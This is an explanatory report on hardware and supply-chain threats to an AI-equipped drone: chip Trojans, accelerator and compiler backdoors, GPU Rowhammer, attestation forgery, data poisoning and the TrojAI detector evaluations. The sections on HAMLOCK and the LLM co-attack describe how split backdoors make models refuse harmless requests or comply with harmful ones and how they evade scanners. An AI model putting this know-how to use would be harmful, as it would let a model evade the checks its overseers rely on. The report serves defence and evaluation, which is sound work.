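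The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three larger sizes, but 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs of cell types at 28 nm had identical patterns, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better pictures would reduce noise but would not solve the problem, because the cells become harder to tell apart as they shrink. The evidence for a trend is weak, since they had only one set of cells at each size and most of the change came in the last step, from 40 to 28 nm.

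Dorschel and colleagues' detection method found all 24 replaced cells from the original test, including the three that the blue team had missed. Compared with the original method for replaced cells, false alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. The researchers developed the method on these same pictures, so it still needs a test on new chips. Finding all 24 cells also suggests that the random changes included none of the identical pairs. When the researchers simulated swaps between those pairs, the method missed most of them.

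To show what an attacker could do with such cells, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor. A processor normally stops ordinary programs from reaching protected memory and settings. Swapping three cells for their opposites in a 65 nm version, and two in a 28 nm version, made the processor grant every request for access, with no change to the wiring. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass firmware checks.

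The researchers tested this processor only in simulation and never manufactured it. They inferred from existing pictures of the same cells that an inspector would miss the change. The backdoor has no trigger, so a test program that attempts a forbidden operation would reveal it. A version that stayed dormant until an attacker activated it would need significantly more swapped cells.

The proposed defence is to keep the confusable cells out of the design. Design software can build the same logic from other cells, and excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013 per cent, its power use by 0.022 per cent and its signal delays by 0.047 per cent. The foundry could still insert the excluded cells, but an inspector can spot them because the design no longer contains anything they resemble. Dorschel and colleagues also ask the suppliers of cell libraries to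 give every cell type a distinct via pattern. Only the chip's designer can exclude cells from the design. A defence ministry can require this for a chip it commissions, but the drone's contractor cannot because it buys a finished accelerator.

Neither study tested chips made on a process finer than 28 nm. Current AI accelerators use much finer processes, with names such as 5 nm and 3 nm. If cells do become more alike as they shrink, the miss rate for an accelerator would be higher than the published rates.

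### Trojans without swapped cells

Both studies limited the attacker to adding or exchanging standard cells, but a foundry could do more. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2013 demonstration by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, who changed the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This alters how a transistor behaves without changing the wiring or the shape of the cells, so an ordinary electron-microscope picture shows nothing unusual.

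In 2014, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues responded with a way to make dopant differences visible under an electron microscope. Work on the technique has continued, and *Large Area Circuit Delayering from the Backside* (2024) describes examining some dopant regions from the back of the chip before removing any wiring. Dopant changes are therefore detectable in principle, but Dorschel and colleagues expect such images to be costly to obtain at consistent quality across a whole chip. They recommend them only where the required assurance justifies the expense.

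In 2016, Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented an analogue Trojan called A2. Its trigger slowly builds up electric charge when a particular signal switches often enough, so it needs very little circuitry and logic tests are unlikely to set it off. It still takes up space on the chip, so an inspector with the layout file might notice an unexpected structure, as Puschner's team noticed added cells. A designer could also include a monitor that raises an alarm when a sensitive wire switches abnormally often.

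Dorschel and colleagues suggest that a designer with a limited budget first protect the layout file on its way to the foundry and avoid cells that are easily confused with one another. The designer should then run electrical tests routinely, and pay for imaging if the chip is critical enough.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays penetrate much further into a chip than electrons, so they could in principle show the circuit without destroying it. Ptychography gives the highest resolution. A narrow X-ray beam scans overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how the chip scatters the beam at each spot, and software calculates a structure that would produce all the recorded patterns. A chip is about 10 millimetres wide, but the X-rays used in *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) penetrated only about 30 micrometres. Levi and Aeppli therefore tilted the chip so that the beam crossed it at an angle,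 and rotated it to get views from many directions.

Their team used this method to image chips from a 16 nm process without cutting out a sample. As a test, they put a small flaw in the design file for one wiring layer, and they found it immediately when they compared the file with the X-ray image. However, the test involved only this one flaw, and they knew where to look. Slow imaging was also a serious limitation. A region 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at a resolution of 19 nm, so a square millimetre would take about four years at that rate. Levi and Aeppli expected brighter X-ray sources to shorten this greatly.

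Resolution has improved since then. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports images with a resolution of 4 nm, fine enough to show the wiring of a modern chip. However, the researchers imaged a sample less than 5 micrometres across, which they had cut out of the chip with an ion beam. Both results also depended on a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *BeST* (November 2026) presents a new way of calculating the images, but the researchers still used a synchrotron. They thinned their chip, a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, from the back before imaging part of it.

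Laboratory instruments are more practical but much coarser. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at NIST by fitting a better X-ray detector to a modified electron microscope. The team imaged a block of about 1,200 cubic micrometres from a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. They estimate that two hours would have given similar quality. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, and they had to grind the chip down to six circuit layers first. They write that the industry has "no great options" for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nm. The drone's buyer therefore cannot yet X-ray an accelerator in this detail and then install it.

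### Searching industrial-scale circuit descriptions

Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise Trojans in circuit descriptions. The networks usually do well on public collections of small example circuits, but these circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, whereas a modern chip can have tens or hundreds of millions. Popryho and colleagues tested whether the networks still work on larger designs.

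They first needed large designs with Trojans in known places. Their software looks for wires that are hard to control or observe, using a scoring system that Sandia National Laboratories published in 1980. Setting an input of the chip to 0 or 1 has a difficulty of 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so the difficulties of its inputs add up, plus 1 for the gate. An AND gate with eight such inputs therefore has a difficulty of 9 for output 1, but only 2 for output 0, because a single 0 is enough. With C₀ and C₁ as these two difficulties and O as the difficulty of observing the wire from outside, the rarity score is

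R = max(C₀, C₁) + α·O, with α between 0.5 and 1.

The software inserts a harmless imitation of a Trojan near wires with high scores. It then checks that the circuit behaves as before while the trigger is inactive. The test designs had between 184,000 and 9.7 million connections.

Popryho and colleagues trained three published detectors on the small public circuits and ran them on the new designs. HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs. On all but the smallest, it did no better than chance at finding the rarest 1 per cent of wires. Netwise processed all the designs but became less sensitive on the larger ones. NetVGE did best, with an overall accuracy of 49 to 70 per cent. Netwise and NetVGE could identify parts of an affected region but not pinpoint the trigger.

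The detectors failed partly because large circuits do not fit whole in a computer's memory. A detector has to split or sample them, which can break the long path between a Trojan's trigger and its payload. The detectors had also not been trained on large designs. Popryho and colleagues think more data alone would not fix the problem, but they did not test this by retraining the detectors on large circuits. The test was also deliberately hard, since the insertion software learned to favour places where detectors were likely to struggle. A buyer should still not rely on accuracy figures from small circuits, particularly as Trojans typically make up far less than 0.1 per cent of a real design, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

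### Testing a processor without its design

Buyers of off-the-shelf chips cannot use most of these methods because they have neither the design nor a reference sample. Such chips make up about 98 per cent of the microelectronics in defence applications, according to a 2022 report cited by Hasan and colleagues. Their method, COVERT, is a form of logic testing for processors that requires neither the design nor a reference sample.

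Processors with the same instruction set, the list of commands that programs can use, have many internal events in common, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address. A test by Hasan and colleagues relies on this. They simulated an open-source processor running standard programs and noted which internal signals were rarely active. A language model described the event behind each of these signals and wrote a short program to trigger it. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again. The buyer can then run the finished programs on a different processor whose design is secret.

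They ran about 360 programs on each of two other processors, again in simulation. Marocchino uses the same instruction set as the first processor but differs in internal structure, and PicoRV32 uses a similar instruction set. Among signals that were active or changing in at most 5 per cent of clock cycles, the programs activated 253 of 304 on Marocchino (83 per cent) and 86 of 101 on PicoRV32 (85 per cent). For triggers that require several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

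These percentages measure how many potential triggers the programs activated, which is an upper limit on how many Trojans they would expose. Someone must also notice the Trojan's effect, and a payload that quietly leaks a key by radio would not change the program's output. Hasan and colleagues could count activated signals because both targets were open-source designs, but the buyer of a chip with a secret design would not know which signals the tests had activated. They also left out signals that had never changed while the standard programs ran on the first processor, and an attacker would probably prefer those. A trigger set off by one particular 64-bit number would remain as hard to find as before.

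The targets were small general-purpose processors. To use the method on the drone's accelerator, the contractor would need an open design with a similar instruction set, and may not find one.

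## Laboratory tests of tampering with AI machines and of attestation

A model that passes every test on an office computer can still give wrong answers on a drone. The accelerator does the model's arithmetic, so anyone who controls the accelerator can change the answers without changing the model file. Researchers have built several such attacks in the laboratory. Others have tested attestation, in which a device signs a statement of what software it is running, and have forged the statement.

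### Backdoors split between a model and a chip

Most published backdoors are entirely in a model's weights, so a scanner that examines the model can examine the whole backdoor. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor between the model and the accelerator. It assumes that the attacker works for a company that builds a custom accelerator for a customer's model, and can therefore change both the weights and the circuit. This scenario excludes commercial GPUs, and would also exclude a drone with an off-the-shelf accelerator. A contractor who orders a custom chip or an FPGA design would be exposed to the attack.

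The attacker alters one neuron, a small calculating unit in the network, so that its output is high only when the picture contains the trigger, a three-by-three-pixel square. This change alone has almost no effect on the rest of the network, and the model still labels the picture correctly. A small circuit added to the accelerator reads a few bits of that neuron's output. When the output is high, a second circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen category, so the picture is assigned to that category.

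Amgain and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of photographs. The altered models lost at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. They gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6 per cent of pictures with the trigger on trusted hardware, and to all of them when the Trojan was active. A version that used three neurons in different layers succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Further training on clean pictures did not remove the backdoor.

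The researchers then ran published detection methods on the altered models. IBD-PSC and TED, which look for pictures that contain a trigger, did no better than guessing. They caught 81 to 100 per cent of such pictures when the backdoor was entirely in the weights, so splitting it clearly made a difference. The other results are less informative because those methods also did poorly against the ordinary backdoor. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which examine a whole model, detected neither backdoor. STRIP and BBCal need only a system's inputs and outputs, so a buyer could use them on the finished machine, where the split backdoor is active. They were close to guessing there and not much better against the ordinary backdoor.

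Amgain and colleagues describe the added circuit as practically impossible to detect, but they did not manufacture it or test it in hardware. They produced the circuit with design software for a 45 nm process and estimated its size and power. It took up at most 0.1 per cent of the chip's area. Its power use was below 0.05 per cent in most designs but reached 3.4 per cent in one compact design, which testers with a reference sample might notice. Imaging might also find the extra cells if the attacker worked at the foundry and the inspector had an unaltered layout file.

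*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the attack to language models. It assumes that a supplier adapts the customer's model to a custom accelerator and delivers the two together. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so raising a single score would not produce a coherent answer. The attacker therefore edits the model's weights to hold the unwanted behaviour, and the hardware switches it on. A circuit compares up to eight pairs of the model's internal values. If every pair is in the expected order, the circuit overwrites a few other values with unusual numbers, which the edited weights turn into the attacker's response.

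The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the attack succeeded.

| Attacker's aim | Model | On trusted hardware | With the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless request | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Refuse a harmless request | Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Comply with a harmful request | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Comply with a harmful request | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 82.0% |
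| Write negatively about a chosen subject | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| Write negatively about a chosen subject | Llama-2-7B | 1.2% | 90.1% |

The trigger can also be a word that the model writes while answering, which a filter on incoming prompts would not detect. This version of the attack made the two models refuse more than 99 per cent of the time. It also made Qwen refuse more ordinary prompts, 17.4 per cent with the Trojan compared with 10.4 per cent without it. A buyer who ran the same prompts on the delivered machine and on a trusted one might notice the difference.

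WeightWatch, a detector that monitors a model's internal values, flagged every triggered prompt when the backdoor was entirely in the weights. Against the split version, it flagged triggered and clean prompts at about the same rate, and three scanners that examine the whole model found nothing. BEAT, which can test the finished machine, caught 93 to 97 per cent of triggered prompts when the model began complying with harmful requests from its first word, with false alarms on 5 per cent of clean prompts. When the attackers delayed the change by 32 tokens, BEAT caught only 5 to 12 per cent.

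The Trojan added 4 lookup tables and 6 flip-flops, the basic logic and storage elements of an FPGA, to a design with about 233,000 lookup tables and 142,000 flip-flops. Estimated power rose by 0.07 per cent. However, Amgain and colleagues took these figures from a design for a toy language model with 260,000 parameters. The models in the table have billions, and for these they apparently imitated the Trojan's effect in software. They also simulated the circuit with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, none of which activated the Trojan, but left physical tests to others.

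### A compiler that adds a Trojan

An attacker who never sees the model can still sabotage the tool that turns it into a circuit. FINN is an open-source compiler that translates a trained network into a design for an FPGA. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) altered an adapted version of FINN to add a Trojan to the network's last layer, which produces the score for each category. The attacker could be a dishonest developer or anyone else who can change part of the tool. As in Thompson's attack on the Unix compiler, the altered tool turns an untampered input into a compromised output.

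This Trojan counts pictures, regardless of their content. In the experiments it acted either on every fifth picture or on every picture from the fifth onwards. It then raised one category's score, lowered it, or swapped the scores of two categories. The circuits ran on a real FPGA board, the PYNQ-Z1. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 10.1 per cent on handwritten digits and from 84.2 to 10.0 per cent on small photographs. Both tasks have ten categories, and the model gave the same answer nearly every time. The mildest version lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

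The Trojan increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.7 per cent and flip-flops by up to 7.5 per cent. Speed hardly changed, and power consumption stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean design's, which was 1.5 to 2 watts. FINN's own simulation did not detect the Trojan because it checks a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reaches five.

A buyer could find the versions of the Trojan in the experiment by running a few dozen pictures through the finished board. Ahmed and colleagues chose a count of five to make the test easy to repeat, and point out that an attacker could choose a larger number. However, the count restarts when the board loses power, which limits how large a number is useful to the attacker. If the drone flies for two hours and analyses 30 pictures a second, the Trojan must act within 216,000 pictures to have any effect. The board in the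 experiment processed about 2,000 photographs a second, so a tester could reach that number in under two minutes. A trigger in the picture itself, like the one in *HAMLOCK*, would not have this weakness.

The contractor could also run the model through a second, trusted copy of FINN and compare the code the two copies generate, as in Wheeler's check on compilers. The finished FPGA configurations would be harder to compare because the software that arranges the circuit is not always deterministic.

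### Memory errors in graphics processors

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession drains charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker needs no special privileges, but must be able to run programs on a GPU that the victim is also using. Cloud customers sometimes share a GPU in this way.

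They found only eight errors in the four sections of memory they attacked, but one was enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits set the scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such error reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Four other image classifiers did equally badly.

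The researchers reported the worst of 50 attempts for each model, although about eight were usually enough. Errors in less important bits had almost no effect. The researchers found no error that hit the corresponding bit of a 32-bit weight. They also found no errors on the A100 data-centre GPU or on the RTX 3080, which they tested in a laptop.

A hash check of the stored model file would miss this attack, because the error is only in the copy loaded on the GPU. The stored file is unchanged and its signature stays valid. To detect the attack, the contractor would have to check the weights again in memory or regularly test the running system on images with known labels.

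Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent in machine-learning programs on the A6000, and put the loss of memory capacity at about 6.5 per cent. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction.

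The advice worked while errors were rare, since two seldom fell in the same block. Later attacks produced many more. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how errors in the GPU's page tables, which control what memory a program can reach, allowed an attacker to take over the whole computer. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to concentrate the readings on the rows that matter. They compared the published attacks on the same type of GPU, the A6000, with error correction switched off:

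| Attack | Errors per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

Lin and colleagues repeated the GPUThor attack on the A6000 with error correction switched on. In four sections of memory, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it corrected wrongly without raising an alarm. They could cause about one detected error an hour. After detecting an error, the GPU kept working for up to ten milliseconds, then stopped until someone reset it. They used both kinds of error to gain full control of the computer. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

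NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, summarised the notice for its members, saying that operators should keep error correction on and also enable the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA says this can block or substantially limit the takeover. In the experiment, however, the triple error let the researchers take over the computer even with the IOMMU enabled. A new driver alone does not fix the problem.

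All four GPUs that GPUThor affected are workstation cards from one NVIDIA generation. Newer cards and cards with other types of memory showed no errors in the same tests. The paper reports no results for small, low-power boards like the drone's, so its exposure is unknown. An attacker would also have to run a program on the drone. The contractor's training machines seem more exposed, particularly if the contractor rents them and shares them with strangers. NVIDIA offers settings that prevent one customer from damaging another's data in this way by giving each a separate region of memory.

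### Tampering with firmware

Eclypsium, a security firm, argued in an October 2026 report that someone who controls the firmware can change a model in memory much more easily. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Firmware, memory controllers, management processors and other devices all influence a running model, so an intruder could use any of them to bias it. Eclypsium gives the example of a code-writing model that begins to recommend weaker security checks. The report is a threat analysis by a company with a commercial interest in the subject. It identifies possible routes of attack but, without an experiment, cannot show how well they would work.

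The usual protection against altered firmware begins when the device starts. In secure boot, a small program fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is invalid, the device stops. In measured boot, the device computes a hash of each piece before running it and keeps the hashes as a record, but does not stop if a piece has been altered. Many devices do both.

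### How attestation works

Attestation lets someone else examine that record. Before a flight, the ground crew's control station could question the drone as follows:

1. **A key in the device.** During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a private key that should never leave it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Measured start-up.** When the crew switches the drone on, the chip records a hash of each piece of firmware.
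3. **A fresh challenge.** The control station sends a random number that it has not used before.
4. **A signed report.** The chip signs the random number and the recorded hashes together with its private key.
5. **Comparison.** The station checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the hashes with the reference values that the maker published for approved firmware.

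The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the drone signed before the tampering. The comparison in the last step is just as important, because a valid signature on unfamiliar hashes only shows that a genuine device is running unfamiliar software.

Many computers keep the record in a trusted platform module (TPM), which is a small security chip or a protected part of the main processor. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into the TPM's registers. It can only add a measurement to what is already there:

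R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here R is the content of the register, m is the hash of the next component, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function. The final value depends on every component and on their order. If the third component is malicious, the second will already have recorded its hash, and no attacker can feasibly find a later measurement that returns the register to the expected value. The weak point is the first piece of code, because nothing measures it. An attacker who controls that code can record the hashes of clean firmware and then run something else.

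A TPM can also lock a secret so that it is available only when the registers hold particular values. The contractor could encrypt the recognition model and lock the decryption key this way. A drone with altered firmware could not then decrypt the model.

A chip can keep its private key in permanent memory, where someone with a good laboratory may be able to read it. With a physical unclonable function, the chip instead derives the key from tiny, accidental differences between chips of the same design, and the key disappears when the power goes off. For instance, certain memory cells each settle at 0 or 1 when they receive power, and the pattern is peculiar to the individual chip. A few cells settle differently from one start to the next, so the chip stores some correction data and uses it to derive the same key every time.

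The maker cannot choose these differences, so it cannot easily produce a second chip with the same pattern. But it has to record the chip's identity while the chip is still held by people who can be trusted. Temperature and age also change the pattern, which matters for equipment that has to work for decades in heat and cold. A chip with a Trojan has a unique pattern too, so a matching pattern does not show that the chip is free of Trojans.

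GPUs need their own attestation because the computer's main processor cannot monitor everything that happens inside them. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign a report on their firmware, which a customer compares with NVIDIA's reference values. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, also calls for accelerators with an identity fixed in hardware, secure storage for keys, and the ability to deny the host computer access to their memory. It notes that on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking still depend on a protected area in the main processor.

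### Forging a report with physical access

A trusted execution environment is a protected area that keeps data secret even from the company that operates the machine. It can also sign a statement that it ran the customer's code, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge these statements.

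*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers extracted the key that a server uses for attestation. The processor encrypts data deterministically before sending it to the memory modules, so the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. The researchers put a probe between a memory module and the circuit board, recorded the encrypted traffic, and worked out the key from the repetitions without breaking the encryption itself. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

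The Intel server had all its security updates and Intel's highest trust status. The researchers could use its key to sign a false report about any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different machine while their own workload ran without protection. They did not need a key from the GPU, because the customer relies on the main processor's report to know which computer the GPU belongs to, and the researchers could forge that report. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside the protected area.

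SecurityWeek notes that WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks similar to TEE.fail, had worked only with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but they consider attacks that require physical access out of scope. Neither company intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

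This position makes sense for a guarded data centre, where few people can open a server. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers check where a processor is, or accept reports only from listed processors in secure places, but a military user in the field can do neither. Thiergart and colleagues also observe that the makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

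TEE.fail attacked servers with removable memory modules, whereas a small board may have its memory soldered in place or use a different kind of encryption, so the paper does not show that the same probe would work on the drone. But the vendor's assurances about attestation would not cover a board in an attacker's hands either, so the drone's buyer would need its own tests of that case.

### A drone that is offline or captured

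Without radio contact, the control station can still carry out attestation before take-off through a cable, provided that it already holds the maker's certificates, the reference values and a list of keys that are no longer valid. An intruder could install an old version of the firmware that contains a known flaw, since its signature is still valid. Many devices prevent this with a version counter that can only go up, but the counter on a drone that has missed an update does not show that the drone's version is old.

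Once the drone is in the air, there may be nobody to send it a challenge. Secure start-up still works, because the drone needs only the maker's public key to check its own firmware. However, if a fault damages the firmware and the drone restarts in flight, secure start-up would block the firmware and the drone would crash. The contractor could store a second signed copy for such cases, but this would take more memory and add another component to protect.

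Capture of a drone is worse, because an enemy who extracts its private key can build a device that answers every challenge correctly, joins the network as the missing drone, and sends false pictures. If each drone has its own key, the operator has to revoke only the stolen one, but must still notice the loss and tell every control station. Encrypting the stored model protects it from someone who copies the memory of a switched-off drone. It helps less if the enemy can start the drone normally, because the accelerator needs the decrypted weights.

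If a crew loses a drone for a day and then finds it, a valid attestation report is weak evidence that no one has tampered with it, because someone may have copied its key to a new board or added a device that attestation does not measure. The crew would do better to keep the drone off the network until a workshop has opened and inspected it.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid attestation report is good evidence that the device holds the expected private key and started with the firmware whose hashes the maker published, provided that nobody has extracted the key or compromised the first code the device runs. The report describes the device only at start-up, so it would still look correct if a memory error changed the recognition model ten minutes later.

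The expected firmware may still be compromised, because comparing hashes misses any change made before release. If the contractor used the doctored compiler from *FINN-Tro* to produce the drone's FPGA configuration and took the reference value from the result, every drone with the Trojan would pass and a drone with a clean configuration would fail.

The attestation report also does not cover the chip's circuits, which have no hash. An accelerator with the *HAMLOCK* circuit would still start with approved firmware and sign an accurate report. A foundry could also put a Trojan in the part of the chip that makes the measurements, and the report could then contain anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines whether rival states could use security features in AI chips to check each other's compliance with a treaty. It counts untrusted suppliers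 among the severe difficulties and lists checking whether a scan of a chip matches its design description as an open research problem. The drone's buyer therefore needs separate grounds for trusting the accelerator before relying on a report it signs.

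## Controlled tests of finding backdoors in trained models

An attestation report can confirm that a drone loaded the approved model, but that model may itself contain a backdoor, so the buyer also has to examine the model. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical examination, but their proofs do not show how well scanners detect the backdoors that people plant in practice. Researchers have measured this by training thousands of models, planting backdoors in about half of them, and having other teams try to identify the backdoored ones.

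### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose someone who labels pictures for the drone's contractor wants the model to mistake tanks for lorries on command. They copy some pictures of tanks, draw a red triangle on each turret, and label the copies "lorry". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on all the pictures, so the model learns to associate the triangle with "lorry". The original pictures keep their correct labels, so the model still recognises tanks without the triangle.

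A careful attacker would also draw the triangle on some buses and cars and label these correctly. Without these examples, the model might call anything with a triangle a lorry, and a tester could find the backdoor by accident. The US intelligence research programme TrojAI used this technique in many of its test models, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

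Training data can create a backdoor even when every label is correct. In tests with malware detectors, the TrojAI evaluators added the trigger only to harmless files and kept the label "harmless". The models could then learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness, even in a malicious file. For the drone, an attacker could draw the triangle on real lorries, and anyone checking the labels would find no mistakes.

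An attacker who can change a model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning the contractor's data. They can download a public model, train it further on poisoned examples, and upload it again under a similar name. They can also edit the weights directly. A method called BadEdit does this by treating certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values. The attacker finds the internal pattern that the trigger produces (the key), calculates the output that would lead to the desired answer (the value), and changes the weights so that the key produces the value. Reese and colleagues report that BadEdit needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and that the trigger's success rate was often close to 100%.

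### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

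In the main experiments, the trigger only made the model write gibberish, which is easy to measure but probably also one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an attack that made a model useless survived later safety training with only 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned. The experimenters poisoned 0.1 per cent for their other aims, but a backdoor that switched off the model's refusals still persisted less strongly. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not show how many an attacker would need to make a model write subtly insecure code.

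Two other results support the finding that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, and *SilentCall* (2026) reports it for a different behaviour, in which an AI agent secretly sends data to an attacker. But when poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones in *SilentCall*, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger. None of these experiments involved picture classifiers. If the pattern also holds for them, the drone's contractor could not counter a labeller's poisoned pictures by buying more clean ones.

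### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme's premise was that an agency buys a model from an outside developer and cannot see the training data. Over the course of the programme, the evaluators released or withheld 19,264 models for testing, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest model had a few small layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

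In a typical round, the evaluators divided the models into three groups. They published the training models and revealed which had backdoors, so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the test models on computers at NIST, and used a third group to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test models through repeated submissions. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran without a network connection, so no team could inspect a test model by hand. Early rounds included about 1,000 training models, but some later ones included only two, one clean and one with a backdoor.

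The first rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. The trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a filter that tinted the whole picture. Some polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger on one zebra could make the model miss that zebra but still detect all the others. Triggers in the text rounds were words or short phrases.

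Other rounds used agents trained by reinforcement learning. One simulated vehicle normally drove to a green target and avoided a red obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or followed it in a particular formation, it drove towards the obstacle instead. This trigger is perhaps the closest to one an enemy could arrange in front of a drone, because it requires no change to the sensor's data.

The evaluators also had to train the clean models well, because a classifier that often confuses two signs can look much like one with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such false alarms a major problem throughout the programme.

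TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability p that a model has a backdoor, and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a clean model, the penalty is 0.69 if a detector estimates a 50 per cent chance of a backdoor, and 4.6 if it estimates 99 per cent. Teams spent a lot of time making their probabilities less extreme, which improved the score without improving detection. The programme later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

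A buyer cannot work out from a high AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold the buyer sets. Half the models in the tests had backdoors, so the results also do not reflect conditions in which backdoors are rare and most alarms are false.

### Statistical analysis of weights

A backdoor can leave traces in the weights. If a triangle turns every vehicle into a "lorry", that category has to accept real lorries and everything with a triangle, so the weights leading to it tend to be larger. One TrojAI team added up the final-layer weights for each category and looked for an outlier. More general detectors work as follows:

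1. Collect many models of a similar design and note which have backdoors.
2. Summarise each layer's weights in a few numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups of models using these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

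Some backdoor detectors can check a suspect model without running it, and the buyer needs no pictures. One such detector took about ten minutes to check all the test models in a malware round, but 34 hours in a round with larger object-detection models.

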